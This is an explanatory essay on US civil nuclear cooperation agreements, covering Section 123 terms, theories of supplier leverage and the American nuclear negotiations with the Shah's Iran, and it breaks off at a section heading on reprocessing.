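# Civil nuclear cooperation agreements and the spread of dual-use technology to future rivals

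## Why states share nuclear technology, and what leverage means

In a civil nuclear cooperation agreement, one government agrees to supply another with reactors, fuel, training or technical information for peaceful use. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, counted more than 2,000 such agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Reactor makers wanted customers, and their governments often wanted lasting influence over the buyer's later actions.

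Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civil and military purposes, and a supplier cannot know who will govern the buyer in thirty years. The Soviet Union trained Chinese nuclear engineers before the two allies split around 1960. The United States supplied Iran's first reactor under the Shah, the monarch overthrown in the 1979 revolution. A realignment is a lasting change in a country's political loyalties, whether through revolution, a break between allies or a change of bloc. How much of a supplier's influence survives a realignment matters again because governments are deciding which partners may have advanced AI chips and models, which are also dual-use.

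### Reactors, enrichment and reprocessing

Reactors and the basic atomic bomb both get their energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes an atom of uranium-235, the atom usually breaks apart, giving off heat and two or three more neutrons, which can split further atoms. A reactor holds this chain reaction at a steady rate and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. In a bomb, the reaction multiplies until the material blows itself apart, within about a millionth of a second. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Most reactors that generate electricity need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90 percent.

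Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Operators today usually use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge has only a small effect, so operators link thousands together.

A plant that enriches uranium for power fuel worries other governments because going from there to weapons grade takes much less work than starting from natural uranium. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Raising that share to 4 percent for power fuel requires removing about 825 atoms of uranium-238. Raising it from 4 percent to 90 percent, which is weapons grade, requires removing only about 167 more. By the industry's measure of separation effort, which also allows for losses, a country that has made power fuel has already done roughly two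 thirds of the work towards weapons-grade uranium.

Plutonium is another route to a bomb. Inside a uranium-fuelled reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also sustain a chain reaction. A large power reactor makes about 200 kilograms of it a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites, assumes that 8 kilograms may be enough for a bomb. Nobody can build a weapon with the plutonium while it is still in the used fuel, because it makes up only about 1 percent of that fuel, which is so radioactive that it has to be handled by remote-controlled machinery behind thick shielding. Reprocessing separates the plutonium chemically. Its civil purpose is to recycle the plutonium as reactor fuel, but a government can also use the separated plutonium in weapons.

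Exporters therefore treat enrichment and reprocessing as the sensitive steps. A country that buys a reactor, imports the fuel and doesn't reprocess it after use gets electricity and trained nuclear engineers, but no bomb material. The distinction is less clear for research reactors, which are small reactors used for training, science and making isotopes, because many of them ran for decades on highly enriched fuel. Engineers trained in a civil programme could also use their skills in a weapons programme. In the 1970s Victor Gilinsky, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, called nuclear energy programmes "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". Miller (2022) disputes this in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*.

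### From secrecy to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

At first, the United States shared almost no nuclear technology. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 denied nuclear information even to Britain, whose scientists had helped build the wartime bomb. Secrecy did not delay other countries for long. The Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949 and Britain in 1952. On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments with fissile material give some of it to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The programme that followed was called Atoms for Peace, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave it a legal basis. Section 123 of that act requires a framework agreement with a country before American firms can export reactors, major reactor parts or nuclear fuel to it. The agreement must now meet nine legal criteria.

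The United States began sharing nuclear technology before the agency was established in 1957. In March 1955 it opened a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and it offered friendly countries technical help with research reactors and enriched uranium to run them. Officials set out their aims in the administration's internal policy of that month. They wanted to maintain American leadership in the field, bind the non-communist countries together, forestall Soviet use of peaceful nuclear technology, secure access to uranium ore and keep nuclear material out of weapons.

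The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), which presents research by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, traces nuclear sharing to the rivalry between Washington and Moscow. Soviet efforts to shame the United States in front of other countries pushed Washington into Atoms for Peace, which it hoped would strengthen the loyalty of client states and attract new ones. Moscow then tried to outdo it with a sharing programme of its own. The two later cooperated on the IAEA and its safeguards (inspections and accounting to detect diversion of nuclear material) because nuclear sharing had begun to endanger their dominance over their own clients. A critical history discussed in an E-International Relations review is harsher about American motives. According to that history, the promise of atomic plenty distracted attention from the lack of progress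 on disarmament, and Washington was reluctant to help Asian and African governments that wanted power plants.

China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, changed American policy. Miller (2015), drawing on the archives of the Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson administrations, argues that US officials favoured wider nuclear sharing arrangements as long as they thought one country's bomb would not prompt many others to build their own. After the Chinese test they feared a domino effect that would spread beyond allies, and they turned to a general ban.

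That ban is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a weapon before 1967, count as nuclear-weapon states. Article I, reproduced in the IAEA Bulletin's *Text of the NPT* (1985), bars them from transferring nuclear explosives, or control over them, to anyone. Every other member promises not to make or acquire such devices and, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), must place all nuclear materials in all its peaceful activities under IAEA safeguards. In return, these states are promised access to peaceful technology, and the nuclear powers pledge to negotiate on disarmament. Any member may leave on three months' notice.

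The promise of access rests on Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). The article leaves all parties an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. According to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, the United States has neither denied nor acknowledged that the right covers making nuclear fuel. A supplier that wants a buyer to forgo enrichment and reprocessing has to obtain that promise separately and offer something in return.

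Military protection was often part of the exchange. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) describes a seventy-year arrangement in which Washington protected its partners with its own nuclear forces and they explicitly renounced nuclear ambitions. This makes the influence of nuclear trade hard to isolate, because an ally that gives way to Washington may be thinking about American protection and hardly about American fuel.

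### Whom suppliers choose to help

Fuhrmann found very little support for the idea that nonproliferation norms governed the trade, which would have meant more help for treaty members than for outsiders. Suppliers signed agreements to strengthen their allies, to improve relations with the enemies of their enemies and, where the supplier was itself a democracy, to support other democracies. The abstract of a seminar version, the Belfer Center's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, reports results from data on nuclear trade. States that had signed the NPT were no more likely than others to receive civil technology, while states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive it. In that version, only non-democratic suppliers favoured countries with which they shared an enemy. The two sets of results need not match, because an agreement permits trade without requiring it. The finding about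 states pursuing weapons does not prove that exporters preferred them, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to seek reactors.

The role of commercial motives is harder to determine. Jeffrey Lantis studied the surge of agreements during the nuclear "renaissance" of the 2000s and concluded that competition for market share shaped suppliers' offers at least as much as strategy did. In several cases, he found hardly any strategic motive. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb*, by contrast, found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most for sensitive nuclear assistance, the kind that brings a recipient closer to a weapon. It found no support for economic explanations. Both findings can be right, because a government may let a firm sell a power reactor for the money but still want a political reason before it releases an enrichment plant.

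In the 1970s, France, Canada and West Germany sent sensitive technology to Asian buyers while the risks were growing, which is hard to explain with any simple rule. *Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026) seeks to explain it by what each supplier considered permissible for itself, given its nuclear history and capabilities. The practical effect for the United States was that buyers could go to other suppliers.

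### What leverage is, and when it fades

Leverage is a supplier's ability to change what a recipient does by granting, conditioning or stopping supply. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). A leading example in the book was Nazi Germany's hold over its small trading partners in south-eastern Europe. Any sovereign government can halt its own exports and imports, so trade gives it power over a partner to the extent that stopping would hurt the partner. How much it would hurt depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, how painful it would be to adjust, and whether another country could replace the lost trade.

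In a simplified notation that is not Hirschman's own, let *V* be the value to the recipient of the supplies still to come, *A* the value of the best substitute, and *D* the cost of giving up whatever the supplier objects to. A threat to stop supply should work only if

*V* − *A* > *D*

and only if the recipient believes the threat. A rival bidder raises *A*. A government that thinks its survival depends on a bomb has a very high *D*, and no offer of reactor fuel is likely to exceed it. Realignment can move everything at once: a new regime may value the old supplier's goods less, find new friends to replace them, and pay a price at home for being seen to give way.

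A country's leverage depends on more than the size of its economy. The economists David Yang and Ernest Liu have tested a set of Hirschman's predictions on modern trade data, and the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than its economic size would suggest.

*V* includes only what is still to come, so it shrinks with every delivery. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard scholar of multinational companies, built a theory on a similar observation about natural resources such as copper and oil in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how the bargain between a company and its host country decays. At first the company is strong, because it can invest elsewhere and has skills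 that the host lacks, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has sunk its money into a mine, it cannot take the mine away, and the host can use the investment as leverage. Local firms meanwhile learn the business. The host then raises taxes, adds conditions and in the extreme case seizes the asset. Vernon described the host's attitude after the company's entry as "What have you done for me lately?", a phrase quoted in *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000), a review of his books.

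The record since then is mixed. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, received nearly full compensation. Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, received none. The theory did much worse in manufacturing. Eden and colleagues cite studies in which bargains lasted, particularly in high technology, because the company kept introducing new products that the host could not copy. Foreign carmakers in Mexico gained bargaining power after they entered the country, as local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them.

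Vernon's theory needs some adjusting to fit nuclear trade. A mining company fears losing property it still owns, whereas a reactor vendor has normally sold the plant, and once it is delivered the vendor's government can no longer withhold it. Russia's project in Turkey is closer to the case Vernon described because Russia will own and operate the plant, as Steptoe's *Increased Geopolitical Turbulence Is Setting the Stage for More Nuclear Energy Partnerships* notes.

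In Hirschman's account, a supplier has influence for as long as trade continues, while in Vernon's it gradually loses that influence after the main delivery. Which account fits a given case depends largely on what the supplier sent. Nuclear transfers come in four kinds. The legal kind includes the consent right, a supplier's contractual right to approve or refuse what a recipient does with supplied material, such as reprocessing it.

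| Kind of transfer | Nuclear examples | What the supplier can do after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Durable equipment | Reactors, turbines, shielded laboratories | Very little, unless the equipment needs the supplier's fuel or parts |
| Recurring supplies | Fuel, spare parts, maintenance | Hold back the next shipment, which hurts if nobody else will sell |
| Knowledge | Training, designs, operating experience | Refuse further teaching; what people have learned stays with them |
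| Legal commitments | Consent rights, safeguards, promises not to enrich | Invoke them, and attach a penalty if it has one |

Most sales combine durable equipment with continuing supplies. A power reactor is durable, but operators typically replace a quarter to a third of its fuel every year or two, so its owner remains a customer. A fuel cut-off still takes effect slowly, because the fuel already in the core lasts for months and a cautious government can stockpile more. The supplier has even less leverage if the reactor runs on natural uranium, since a country with its own uranium may learn to make the fuel at home.

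Assessing a supplier's leverage requires asking whether the recipient changed course because of the supply, and what it did when supply stopped. The main difficulty is showing causation. Suppliers pick allies, as Fuhrmann's results suggest, and allies tend to agree with them anyway, so a recipient's good behaviour may owe nothing to reactors or fuel. Cut-offs are better evidence but a skewed sample. A successful threat ends the dispute before any shipment stops, so actual cut-offs are mostly cases where threats failed or nobody made them in time.

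## What a Section 123 agreement lets the United States control

A country without nuclear weapons needs a Section 123 agreement before it can buy an American power reactor. The State Department negotiates these agreements with the Energy Department's help and consent. According to the Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*, the United States had 26 in force in December 2024. The partners included 50 countries, among them Russia and China, as well as the IAEA and Taiwan.

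### From request to use

Once the negotiators have a text, the State Department writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, in which it assesses whether the safeguards and peaceful-use promises are adequate. A classified annex summarises the relevant intelligence. The president must then find in writing that the agreement will promote American defence and security and poses no "unreasonable risk" to them.

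Congress then reviews the agreement. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, sets out the timetable. The president consults the foreign affairs committees for 30 days, then submits the agreement to both chambers for another 60. Only days of "continuous session" count. These include weekends but not breaks of more than three days, and the count restarts when a two-year Congress ends, so the 90 days can take most of a year. When too few days remained in 2016 to renew the agreement with Norway, Congress passed a separate law to approve it.

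An ordinary agreement takes effect after the 60-day congressional review unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. Since the president can veto that resolution, opponents in practice need a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The president may exempt an agreement from any of the nine legal criteria after finding that insisting on them would seriously harm nonproliferation aims or endanger security. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it. No agreement now in force was approved this way. In 2006, Congress passed a special law that waived some of the requirements for India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT.

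Even with an agreement in force, a reactor cannot leave the United States without an export licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission must find, among other things, that IAEA safeguards will apply to the goods, that the buyer will guard them properly, and that it will not resell or reprocess anything without American approval. If the commission finds that an export fails these tests, the president can still authorise it by executive order, subject to another 60-day review by Congress.

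Each later export of fuel also needs a licence or other authorisation, so a government that comes to power ten years after the reactor starts up will still need US approval for its next load of American fuel. The act also forbids nuclear exports to any country on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, unless the president waives the ban. A change of regime can therefore end supply quickly if it leads the United States to list the country.

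The agreement requires the buyer to get American approval for certain later activities, such as sending used fuel abroad for reprocessing. Officials call such an approval a subsequent arrangement. The Secretary of Energy publishes a finding that the approval will not harm American security and then waits at least 15 days. For reprocessing, Congress also receives a report explaining the reasons. If the plant did no reprocessing before March 1978, officials must give "foremost consideration" to timely warning, meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the plutonium into a bomb. The first request came in August 1978, when Japan asked to send used fuel to Britain.

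### Know-how travels separately

An American company that wants to train the buyer's engineers or transfer reactor designs follows a separate procedure under Part 810 of the federal energy regulations. It covers mostly unclassified technology and services, including operating information and help with making fuel. The Secretary of Energy authorises transfers with the State Department's agreement, after consulting other agencies. Some activities and destinations have a general authorisation, while others need specific approval.

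A Part 810 authorisation does not require a Section 123 agreement, though having one counts in a country's favour. With this authorisation, a firm can therefore teach foreign engineers whose government has accepted none of the nine criteria. Inspections do little to control what is taught. *Minding the Gaps* (Squassoni 2008), a critique of the nuclear deal with India, points out that IAEA safeguards do not cover technology and that nothing prevents the transfer of knowledge.

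China illicitly used Western reactor-design software in its programme to build nuclear propulsion for warships, according to a former head of the State Department bureau that negotiates Section 123 agreements (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). The misuse came to light after the United States concluded a new agreement with China in 2015. Chinese military hackers had already stolen reactor designs from the American company Westinghouse, so not all of the technology reached China through legal trade.

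### The nine criteria

The wording in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* sets minimum terms for any agreement with a country that does not have nuclear weapons. Arranged by when they apply, the nine criteria look like this:

| What the buyer accepts | When it applies |
|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities in the country, as a condition of continued supply | Before each delivery |
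| Safeguards on everything supplied, for as long as the country holds it | During use, and after the agreement ends |
| No use in nuclear explosives or for any other military purpose | During use |
| No transfer to anyone else without US consent | During use |
| Adequate physical security | During use |
| No enrichment or reprocessing without US approval | During use |
| Storage of plutonium and highly enriched uranium only at sites the US has approved | During use |
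| The same terms for anything built with sensitive technology from the US | During use |
| Return of material and equipment if the US demands it | After a nuclear test or the end of IAEA safeguards |

Most of the criteria govern what a buyer does with goods it already has. Only the condition on continued supply has an obvious penalty, because Washington can refuse the next licence. The others depend on the buyer keeping its word or wanting something else from the United States.

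Of the terms in a Section 123 agreement, perpetual safeguards come closest to being designed for a buyer that later changes sides. The buyer promises to keep safeguards on the supplied goods, and on any plutonium made with them, even if the agreement is "terminated or suspended for any reason". This promise matters because the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lapses if a country leaves the NPT. Under international law, a revolutionary government inherits its predecessor's commitments, so it would still be bound by this one, but it might not let inspectors in.

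Consent rights depend on where the material and equipment came from. A country that loads Russian fuel into an American reactor needs American approval to reprocess that fuel, because the reactor produced the plutonium in it. The same rule applies to American fuel in a Russian reactor. But if the country enriches its own uranium in centrifuges bought elsewhere, the standard consent right does not apply. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* (2023) gives this gap as the reason many nonproliferation experts want partners to renounce enrichment and reprocessing.

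The United States also has a poor record of tracking what it sent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the agencies responsible had no complete inventory of American nuclear material abroad. Most partners had to report their holdings only when asked, and officials had rarely asked. In a 1993 search, the agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 of roughly 17,500 kilograms of exported highly enriched uranium. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) adds that the agreements give American officials no right to enter the sites and check security. Partners allowed 55 visits between 1994 and 2010, and American teams found that security met international guidelines only about half the time. The agencies replied that checking inventories with every partner each year was unnecessary. IAEA inspectors have access to declared material,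 but the United States would have difficulty demanding the return of uranium it cannot locate.

### The right to demand return

Under the minimum terms, the United States may demand its material and equipment back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device, or if it "terminates or abrogates" an IAEA safeguards agreement. A revolution or a new alliance with an American rival does not trigger this right. Cheating on inspections may not trigger it either, because the provision does not mention material violations of safeguards, which Section 129 of the act lists as a ground for ending exports. The law also does not require the right in agreements with recognised nuclear-weapon states, so it need not apply to China.

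There appears to be no public record of the United States ever invoking the right. Washington has recovered nuclear material from abroad many times, but by other means.

The United States supplied a research reactor at Dalat in South Vietnam under Atoms for Peace. In March 1975, as communist forces closed in, two American engineers packed up its uranium fuel under sniper fire and got it out hours before the city fell. They also meant to take a container holding 80 grams of plutonium, about a hundredth of what a crude bomb needs. The Seattle Times' *U.S. Lost Plutonium In Vietnam* (1997) reports that they took a container of polonium by mistake, and nobody tested it until 1979. The reactor stayed in place, and Vietnam's new ally, the Soviet Union, made up for the lost fuel. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that Soviet specialists overhauled the reactor and that it went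 back into service in 1984.

The reactor fuel left Venezuela only after relations with the United States improved. The country's sole research reactor stopped operating in 1991, leaving 13.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to more than 20 percent. Britain and the United States had supplied it before the socialist government took power, and it was still there in 2026. According to The Aviationist's *Highly Enriched Uranium Removed from Venezuela by Joint U.S., UK, and IAEA* (2026), the removal followed a gradual normalisation of relations after Operation Absolute Resolve, in which US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro that January. Venezuelan scientists then helped to pack the uranium, which reached the United States in early May. The account by the NNSA (2026), the US nuclear security agency that ran the removal, describes cooperation with the Venezuelan authorities and does not mention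 any legal right of return. Neither trigger for that right had occurred, since Venezuela had not tested a weapon or ended its safeguards.

Most other returns were voluntary. In 1996 the United States set up a programme to take back research reactor fuel. According to the Arms Control Association, it covered nearly 20,000 kilograms of enriched uranium sent to 41 countries, including about 5,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Even willing partners cannot always return material. GAO found that about 12,400 kilograms of the exported highly enriched uranium did not qualify for removal. Officials believed most of it was in German, French and Japanese reactor fuel that the United States had no way to dispose of and considered well protected.

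The United States probably could not enforce its right of return against a hostile government. The two events that trigger the right also oblige Washington to stop nuclear exports under Section 129, unless the president grants a waiver. By the time the United States could demand its goods, it would normally have ended supply, so refusing to return them would bring no further penalty under the act. A government that had just tested a bomb would also have decided that it could bear the consequences. A power reactor cannot be shipped home, and moving used fuel requires shielded containers, trained crews and access to the site. To compel a return, Washington would have to rely on sanctions, pressure from other suppliers or force, all of which it could use without the clause. The right may still be useful as a legal claim that a friendlier government could later honour.

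The agreement with India shows how much negotiation can weaken the right to demand return. In *Briefing on Status of US-India Civil Nuclear Deal*, Burns (2007), the chief American negotiator, insisted that the text preserved this right. But as analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, read the agreement in *Issues in US-India Nuclear Cooperation*, Washington could exercise the right only during the one-year notice period before the agreement ended, and first had to consider whether a changed security environment had justified India's action. They knew of no other Section 123 agreement with such a limit. The paper also quotes Burns telling an Indian newspaper that demanding return "is a choice; it is not automatic".

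### How the terms tightened

The first agreements contained far fewer controls. The 1954 version of Section 123 required a buyer to maintain whatever safeguards the agreement specified, to keep the material out of weapons and other military uses, and not to pass it to unauthorised people. It did not require inspection of the whole country or give the United States a general veto over reprocessing. Canada and Taiwan signed in 1955, before the IAEA existed.

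India's nuclear test in 1974 led Congress to pass the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978. The act added the nine criteria to Section 123 and made comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply. It also required the United States to stop exports to any country that tested a device or broke its safeguards commitments.

Existing partners had agreed to weaker terms, so the act required the president to renegotiate. The U.S. Code's *Sec. 2153c* extends this duty to material and equipment that partners already had. Congress could not force foreign governments to accept stricter terms, so Washington had to offer future supply in exchange for control over past deliveries. A country that no longer wanted American fuel had little reason to agree.

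The act was also supposed to make the United States a dependable supplier to countries that followed the rules. Changing the rules after delivery was hard to reconcile with that aim. In an early review, GAO called the act an important step but judged its results limited, and reported considerable hostility from foreign trading partners and the American nuclear industry. It recommended amending the act to win wider acceptance while keeping its goals.

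In the defence act for 2020, Congress added another condition, based on the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, including to places a government has not declared. If a country is not implementing an Additional Protocol, the president may not send Congress the proliferation assessment that every new cooperation agreement needs. But the ban lifts 90 days after the president submits a report explaining how the cooperation agreement would serve American security without contributing to proliferation. The ban also does not apply to governments that already had a cooperation agreement in June 2019. This exempts Argentina and Brazil, the only current partners without an Additional Protocol in Kerr and Nikitin's table.

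### Enrichment and reprocessing: three different bargains

The law requires American consent before a partner enriches or reprocesses material covered by the agreement. It does not specify how freely Washington may give that consent, and it does not require partners to give up either technology. Agreements that meet the same legal minimum therefore differ widely on both points.

The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms. Its 2009 agreement bars it from having any enrichment or reprocessing plant on its territory, whoever supplied the technology and wherever the uranium came from. It also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before American exports could begin. If the country breaks the ban, the United States may end cooperation and demand its goods back, so Washington can act long before a nuclear test. The Emirates may ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another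 Middle Eastern country better terms.

A State Department spokesman called the agreement "the gold standard" in 2010, and the name stuck. Few other countries accepted a similar ban, although Taiwan did in its 2013 agreement. After an internal review, the Obama administration announced in December 2013 that it would consider each country separately. Vietnam's agreement, signed in 2014, contains only a political statement in its preamble that the country intends to buy its fuel on the international market.

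The dispute over the Gold Standard is about what the United States should do when a buyer refuses it. The former State Department official writing in *The Foreign Service Journal* would prefer strict terms, and recalls repeatedly pressing Saudi Arabia for them without success. But rival suppliers ask for less, which weakens the American position, and the official thinks the statutory minimum is better than no agreement. This argument is strongest when the buyer has a serious alternative. If it has none, a supplier that settles early for the minimum gives up a ban that would also have covered equipment from other suppliers.

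Japan got the opposite treatment. For a decade after 1978, it sought American approval each time it wanted to ship used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. In its 1988 agreement, the United States gave advance consent for 30 years. This consent, which GAO called "blanket authority", also covered reprocessing and storage at agreed facilities in Japan. Congress did not block the agreement, but *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (Brookings, 2022) argues that Congress had meant the government to keep such rights, and that the wording and history of the act do not allow long-term advance consent.

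The change reduced Washington's leverage, because every time Japan had to seek approval, Washington had a chance to attach conditions. Japan had a reasonable case for the change, since it could hardly be expected to spend billions on a reprocessing plant without knowing whether a foreign government would let it run. The Carnegie analysts noted in their critique of the Indian deal that the United States had kept the right to revoke its consent in earlier agreements. But using that right against an ally with an expensive plant in operation would be much harder than refusing a single shipment. The agreement's original 30-year term ended in 2018, and it now continues until one side ends it.

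South Korea's terms lie between these two. The Koreans have long wanted the same freedom as Japan, and the American government studied a possible compromise with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* (2014) noted that the two countries were doing joint research on reprocessing, though the United States then had no plans to transfer the technology to anyone. Their 2015 agreement set up a high-level commission through which the two governments can agree to let South Korea enrich American uranium to below 20 percent. It also gave advance consent to some early steps in handling used fuel, but not to separating plutonium.

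For ten years the commission produced no such permission. In November 2025, President Trump and President Lee Jae-myung issued a joint statement in which the United States supported, subject to the existing agreement and American law, a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The statement did not grant consent, so South Korea would still need written approval before enriching American uranium, and any plan to reprocess American fuel would have to go through the subsequent-arrangement procedure, including the question of timely warning.

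## Bargaining before delivery: the United States and the Shah, 1957 to 1978

In the 1970s the United States tried to set strict terms for selling power reactors to Iran before delivering any, when a supplier's leverage is greatest. Iran was an ally with oil money and other sellers to choose from, and the two governments argued over the terms for four years. Their negotiators initialled a text in July 1978, six months before the Shah fled Iran.

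### What the United States delivered

Iran and the United States signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement on 5 March 1957, under Atoms for Peace. It brought Iran a single 5-megawatt research reactor in Tehran, which ran on highly enriched uranium. A large power reactor produces several hundred times as much heat. *The Shah's Atomic Dreams* (Milani, 2010) dates the gift of the reactor to 1959, and *Beyond the NPT* (Felci) reports that it opened in 1967.

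Washington also limited the fuel supply to 6 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran asked for another 20.2 kilograms to refuel the reactor and raise its power. Together, the two amounts were roughly what the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb, and the State Department put the request on hold. In a cable summarised by the National Security Archive (2009), Jack Miklos, the deputy head of the American embassy, worried that the delay would confirm Iran's fears that the United States was unreliable.

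Iran also built up a trained workforce. It sent students to Western universities, and the Shah gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a $20 million endowment as part of this effort. Britain's Harwell laboratory agreed in 1975 to train Iranian staff. By 1977 the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran had more than 1,500 employees, and the Shah had allowed them to become the best paid in government.

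Milani notes that the US government barred American companies from reactor contracts in Iran until it had settled its own concerns, which took until the summer of 1978. By then German and French companies were building four power reactors there. Iranian leaders have since complained that the West gladly gave the Shah the nuclear technology it denies to the Islamic Republic, and a common but false version of the story is that Washington built his power programme.

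| Supplier | What Iran received or arranged | Position in autumn 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Research reactor with highly enriched fuel | In Tehran since 1967 |
| United States | Up to eight power reactors | No sale; the governments had not signed the agreement |
| West Germany | Two power reactors at Bushehr | Under construction |
| France | Power reactors at Darkhovin | Two under construction |
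| France and partners | Right to 10 percent of the output of the Eurodif enrichment plant | Not yet producing |
| Britain | Staff training and technical advice | Agreements in place since 1975 |

### How the Shah spread his orders

The Shah could afford a large programme because oil revenue jumped after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. That year he asked Akbar Etemad, a nuclear physicist, for a plan. Two weeks later, by Milani's account, he read the 13-page plan and told the prime minister to fund it, without any discussion in parliament. The target was 23,000 megawatts, or about 23 large reactors, within some twenty years. Iranian officials expected oil production to fall sharply from about 1990 and wanted to keep the remaining oil for export and for making chemicals.

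French and German companies moved quickly. The French reactor builder Framatome signed contracts in 1974. In November of that year, its German competitor Kraftwerk Union signed a letter of intent for two reactors at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast. The reactors were to cost about $3 billion and be completed in 1981. The German government estimated that the sale would save 12,000 jobs for six years.

The Shah also invested in fuel production. He lent France $1 billion for Eurodif, an enrichment plant that France was building with European partners, and in return got the right to buy a tenth of its output. Because the plant was in southern France, Iran had a claim on enriched uranium but no access to the machinery that made it.

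Felci argues that the Shah wanted to spread his orders among several countries regardless of American strictness, and cites Anthony Parsons, the British ambassador, who thought that Iran's special relationship with Washington made the Shah keener to limit his practical dependence on the United States. The Shah also wanted British help as a counterweight to the French and Germans. The dates support Felci, since Iran made its first French and German deals in 1974, before the American talks reached deadlock.

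The Shah still hoped to buy about half of Iran's nuclear programme from the United States. The State Department's 1975 *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Working Group* put the prospective business at six to eight plants and $6.4 billion. Iran was also prepared to pay a fifth of the cost of Uranium Enrichment Associates, a private enrichment plant planned in the United States. Iran's share of the output would have fuelled 27,000 megawatts of capacity, more than its whole programme.

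Washington therefore had much to lose by refusing. The American economy was heading into recession, and the Shah was spending billions on American weapons. Each European contract also raised *A*, the value of the best substitute in the earlier simplified account of leverage. Richard Helms, the American ambassador, warned in November 1975 that Iran's other uranium projects would meet most of its needs if even half of them succeeded.

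### What officials feared

In June 1974, a month after India's nuclear test, a journalist asked the Shah whether Iran would have nuclear weapons. He reportedly replied, "without any doubt, and sooner than one would think". Iranian officials denied the remark at once, but added that Iran might revise its policy if other countries armed themselves. (Milani puts the remark in February, though the American cables about it date from late June.)

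American officials had already calculated that the planned reactors would produce enough plutonium each year for 600 to 700 warheads. That month, State Department officials wrote that if the Shah's dictatorship collapsed, dissidents or terrorists might seize nuclear material, and "an aggressive successor to the Shah" might want nuclear weapons to complete Iran's military dominance of the region.

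Intelligence analysts were more concerned about the Shah's own intentions. The CIA's *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1974) estimated that Iran would need at least a decade to carry out a weapons programme, though with foreign help it might test a single device sooner. Among the countries at that stage, the analysts expected Pakistan and Iran to be the most strongly drawn to nuclear weapons. They had "no doubt" that Iran would follow if the Shah was still alive in the 1980s, Iran had the necessary facilities and other countries had gone ahead. A National Intelligence Estimate of May 1975, excerpted by the Azerbaijani news agency Trend, again raised the question of his intent. Two months later Miklos suggested that Iran's interest in plutonium came partly from a wish to keep open the option of building weapons.

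Officials found it harder to take the risk of political upheaval seriously while the Shah looked secure. In his April 1975 memorandum *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement with Iran*, Defense Secretary Schlesinger warned of instability in the Middle East and wanted no plutonium stockpiles there without adequate controls. But that same year the embassy in Tehran complained, in *Telegram From the Embassy in Iran to the Department of State*, that an intelligence estimate overstated dissent in Iran. In a 1977 survey of Iran's atomic energy officials, the embassy described one man as "probably the only one" with an anti-American bias.

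Henry Kissinger, who ran the negotiations as secretary of state until January 1977, told The Washington Post in 2005 that he did not think proliferation had come up, but the documents show that it did. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2025), he considered the spread of nuclear weapons "inevitable" but wanted to slow it down. Byrne and Burr (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, quote him telling advisers in 1977 that even a decade's delay would be worth the effort.

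### The dispute over reprocessing

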